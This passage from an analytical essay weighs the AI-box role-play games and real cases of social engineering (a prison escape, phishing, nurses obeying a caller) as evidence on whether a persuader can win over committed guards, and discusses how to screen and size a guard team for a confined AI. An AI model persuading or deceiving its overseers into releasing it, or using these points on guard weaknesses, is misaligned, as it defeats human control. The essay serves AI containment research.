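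The players risk very little by comparison. When a reader raised this objection, datawitch replied that the game is also much easier than the real task, because the gatekeeper faces an ordinary human for a couple of hours instead of a superhuman AI for eight hours a day. That is reasonable, but nobody knows which difference is larger, and datawitch did not claim that they cancel out.

Secrecy makes the games harder to trust. Another reader argued that a reported win is weak evidence that the gatekeeper gave in, because he might have taken a bribe to say so or wanted other people to worry more about AI. The reader suggested that a trusted third party read the log and publish a few facts about it. Another forum member had already read the log of Tuxedage's win and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. That check makes cheating less likely, but outsiders still do not know how hard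 the gatekeeper tried to resist.

A better argument for secrecy than keeping readers from feeling superior is that privacy may affect how people play. According to datawitch, the conversation included things that neither friends nor strangers on the forum were meant to see, and would have gone differently without privacy. A public game would also give the gatekeeper another reason to hold out, to avoid being known as the person who let the AI out. Publishing the logs might therefore make the results easier to check but change what they measure.

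The best argument for the role-play is that only it tests someone who expects persuasion, knows exactly what the persuader wants and has resolved to refuse. Yudkowsky's rules also have the gatekeeper play someone who knows the AI project intimately, so a gatekeeper who gives in can't easily blame ignorance. A defender of boxing can easily dismiss the other cases by saying that the employee who clicked was fooled, the workshop guest never meant to refuse, and Mitchell may not have had much resolve. More data on phishing would not answer a person who says he would recognise the request and turn it down.

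### How writers on AI confinement have used them

In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2016) cited both research on people's vulnerability to manipulation and the role-play wins of Yudkowsky and other players. They concluded that an untrusted AI above some level of intelligence should not hold two-way conversations with anyone, and that at a still higher level even its log files need careful handling. Their passage on the games mentions that gatekeepers had money at stake but not that two of Yudkowsky's five opponents held out.

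A decade later, *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) based its case on the history of social engineering, experiments on persuasion and an AI agent's recent attempt to get malicious code approved, rather than on the role-play.

The reader who brought up prison officers used real life as evidence against the game. Others in the discussion thought the game showed something about human weakness but little about AI safety. One commenter replied that it still matters, because AI companies have people read a model's output and decide whether to approve the model for wider use. They thought many employees at these companies were overconfident about how well they could resist persuasion.

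These writers disagree partly because they are addressing different claims. The prison comparison is about how often persuasion succeeds, whereas a few wins by the AI refute only the claim that persuasion never succeeds.

### How far each should move a reader

Evidence supports a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. A reader multiplies their odds on the claim by this ratio to get their new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A reader who starts at even odds and sees evidence with a ratio of 5 should end at odds of 5 to 1, or a probability of about 83 per cent.

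The table gives rough ratios for the three claims. They are judgements, except for the range for claim B, which comes from a calculation.

| Claim | Secret role-play | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| A, if commitment means a duty the person knows about | Little bearing | Establishes it |
| A, if commitment means a firm resolve | About 5 | Slightly above 1 |
| B | 1.5 to 6, ignoring unreported games | Counts against it as a general rule |
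| C | About 1 | About 1 |

Claim A is that a persuader can win over some people who have committed themselves to refusing. If a known duty counts as such a commitment, Mitchell's case proves the claim. The games are then not needed as evidence, and they would add little anyway because the players had no duty to anyone.

If commitment requires firm resolve, the public record, despite its size, is weak evidence that committed people can be persuaded. Among many thousands of prison officers and bankers, some will have a duty but little resolve, and persuaders who can choose their targets will tend to find them. Cases like Mitchell's would therefore turn up even if no one could persuade a resolute person.

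The games are better evidence on this point, because the players declared their resolve beforehand. Suppose reports like those of Yudkowsky's first two wins had a 50 per cent chance of appearing if claim A is true. If it is false, they could still appear because the players were less firm than they said or secretly hoped the AI would win. If the chance of that is 10 per cent, the likelihood ratio is 5. A reader who trusts the players more might choose 5 per cent and get a ratio of 10, while a more suspicious reader might choose 25 per cent and get 2. The ratio stays low because the conversations are secret, so nobody can read them to check whether the gatekeeper really struggled.

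Later wins by other players add less evidence than independent reports would, since the same explanation, that people give in mainly because no real AI will escape, could account for all of them. Three independent reports with a likelihood ratio of 5 each would have a combined ratio of 125, but the combined ratio is lower if the reports share this explanation. Mitchell and Hanes are more independent of each other, since the reasons for doubting her resolve are unrelated to the reasons for doubting his.

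Claim B is that a persuader can win over most committed people in one conversation. Suppose the true success rate is either 70 per cent, which would make claim B true, or 20 per cent. The chance of exactly three wins in five games is 31 per cent at the higher rate and 5 per cent at the lower one, so that result is about six times as likely at the higher rate. If the two possible rates are 60 and 40 per cent, it is only 1.5 times as likely. Five games can distinguish a very persuasive player from a poor one, but they can't show whether the true rate is just above or just below half.

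Unreported games could easily reverse this result. If there were 20 more games and the AI won four of them, the evidence would favour a win rate of 20 per cent over one of 70 per cent by about 7,000 to 1, although the other players might have been less persuasive than Yudkowsky. Unreported games might also support the higher rate. A reader in Tuxedage's discussion vaguely remembered a blogger's series of games in which every gatekeeper but one released the AI, but warned that the blogger could have made it up.

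Yudkowsky's page suggests announcing each game in a public forum before playing it, which would let readers count the games that nobody wrote up. But datawitch and the opponent skipped this step and told only a few friends.

The same calculation gives absurd results for the nurses. Obedience by 21 of 22 is about 100 billion times more probable if the true rate is 70 per cent than if it is 20 per cent. Obedience by two of 18 is about 530,000 times more probable at 20 per cent than at 70. Multiplying the ratios for the two experiments would favour 70 per cent by nearly 190,000 to 1, even though neither rate fits either experiment. The calculation fails because it assumes a single rate for all conditions. The record therefore counts against claim B as a general rule, but it leaves open that most people would give in under particular conditions, such as those of Dr Smith's call.

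Neither source is much evidence for or against claim C, that a sufficiently able persuader can win over almost anyone, because all the persuaders in the table were human.

Applying evidence about human persuaders to more capable ones requires a separate inference, and the best measurements concern opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 48 per cent of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to different groups of humans. The AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length. This suggests that the same limits could be a simple precaution for a real overseer, though these participants had no duty to resist persuasion.

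### Whether the record is about the wrong people

Clerks, nurses and shoppers may be the wrong people to compare with an AI's guards. Babcock and colleagues (2017) note in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* that security research studies laypeople, while an AI would have only a few guards, whom its developers could screen and train.

Long experience did not protect Hanes or the prison officer Gene Palmer, but we know of them only because they failed. The controlled studies of phishing courses and lie detection are more useful evidence, and they suggest that general training offers little protection.

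Judging by Rank and Jacobson's study of nurses, specific knowledge and the chance to consult colleagues may help much more, and a laboratory could give its guards both.

The cases provide less evidence on screening. Supervisors at Clinton had recognised Mitchell as a risk but were too short-staffed to act, so a laboratory would need enough spare staff to be able to turn people away.

Having few guards may matter as much as choosing them well. If 100 ordinary employees could each release an AI, and each had a 10 per cent chance of giving in, at least one would almost certainly do so. With five guards who each have a 2 per cent chance, the risk from a single attempt on each is just under 10 per cent. If the AI could try all five every week for a year, and the attempts were independent, its chance of success would be over 99 per cent. Guards probably differ in ways that persist, which would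 lower that figure, but even a small, careful team is a weak defence if the AI gets unlimited attempts.

However, real gatekeepers will often be less careful than these ideal guards. Many will be tired or in a hurry, and some will approve an AI's routine requests all afternoon, much as Clorox's help desk agents reset passwords. We can learn far more about such people from the public record than from the role-play.

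The same reply applies to the role-play. Yudkowsky's opponents could give one question their full attention, so they resemble a senior official deciding whether to release an AI more than an engineer approving its next request for access. The games are therefore the closer comparison for a formal decision that everyone recognises as important. The phishing tests, the help desk and the prison are closer to the small permissions that might add up to a release.

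Yudkowsky listed variants of the game that would bring it closer to those cases, but he left them for others to try because he lacked the time. In one, any of several gatekeepers can release the AI, but they are authorized to do so only together. The AI may speak to any of them in secret, and that person may report the conversation to the others, truthfully or not. Matt was in a similar position at Clinton, where he worked on employees individually and any of them could have reported him. In another variant, the AI can win by getting the gatekeepers to accept a harmful gift, and a third party reads the chat to decide whether it has done so. This variant would count releases obtained by deception, which the original rules exclude and which make up most of the table.
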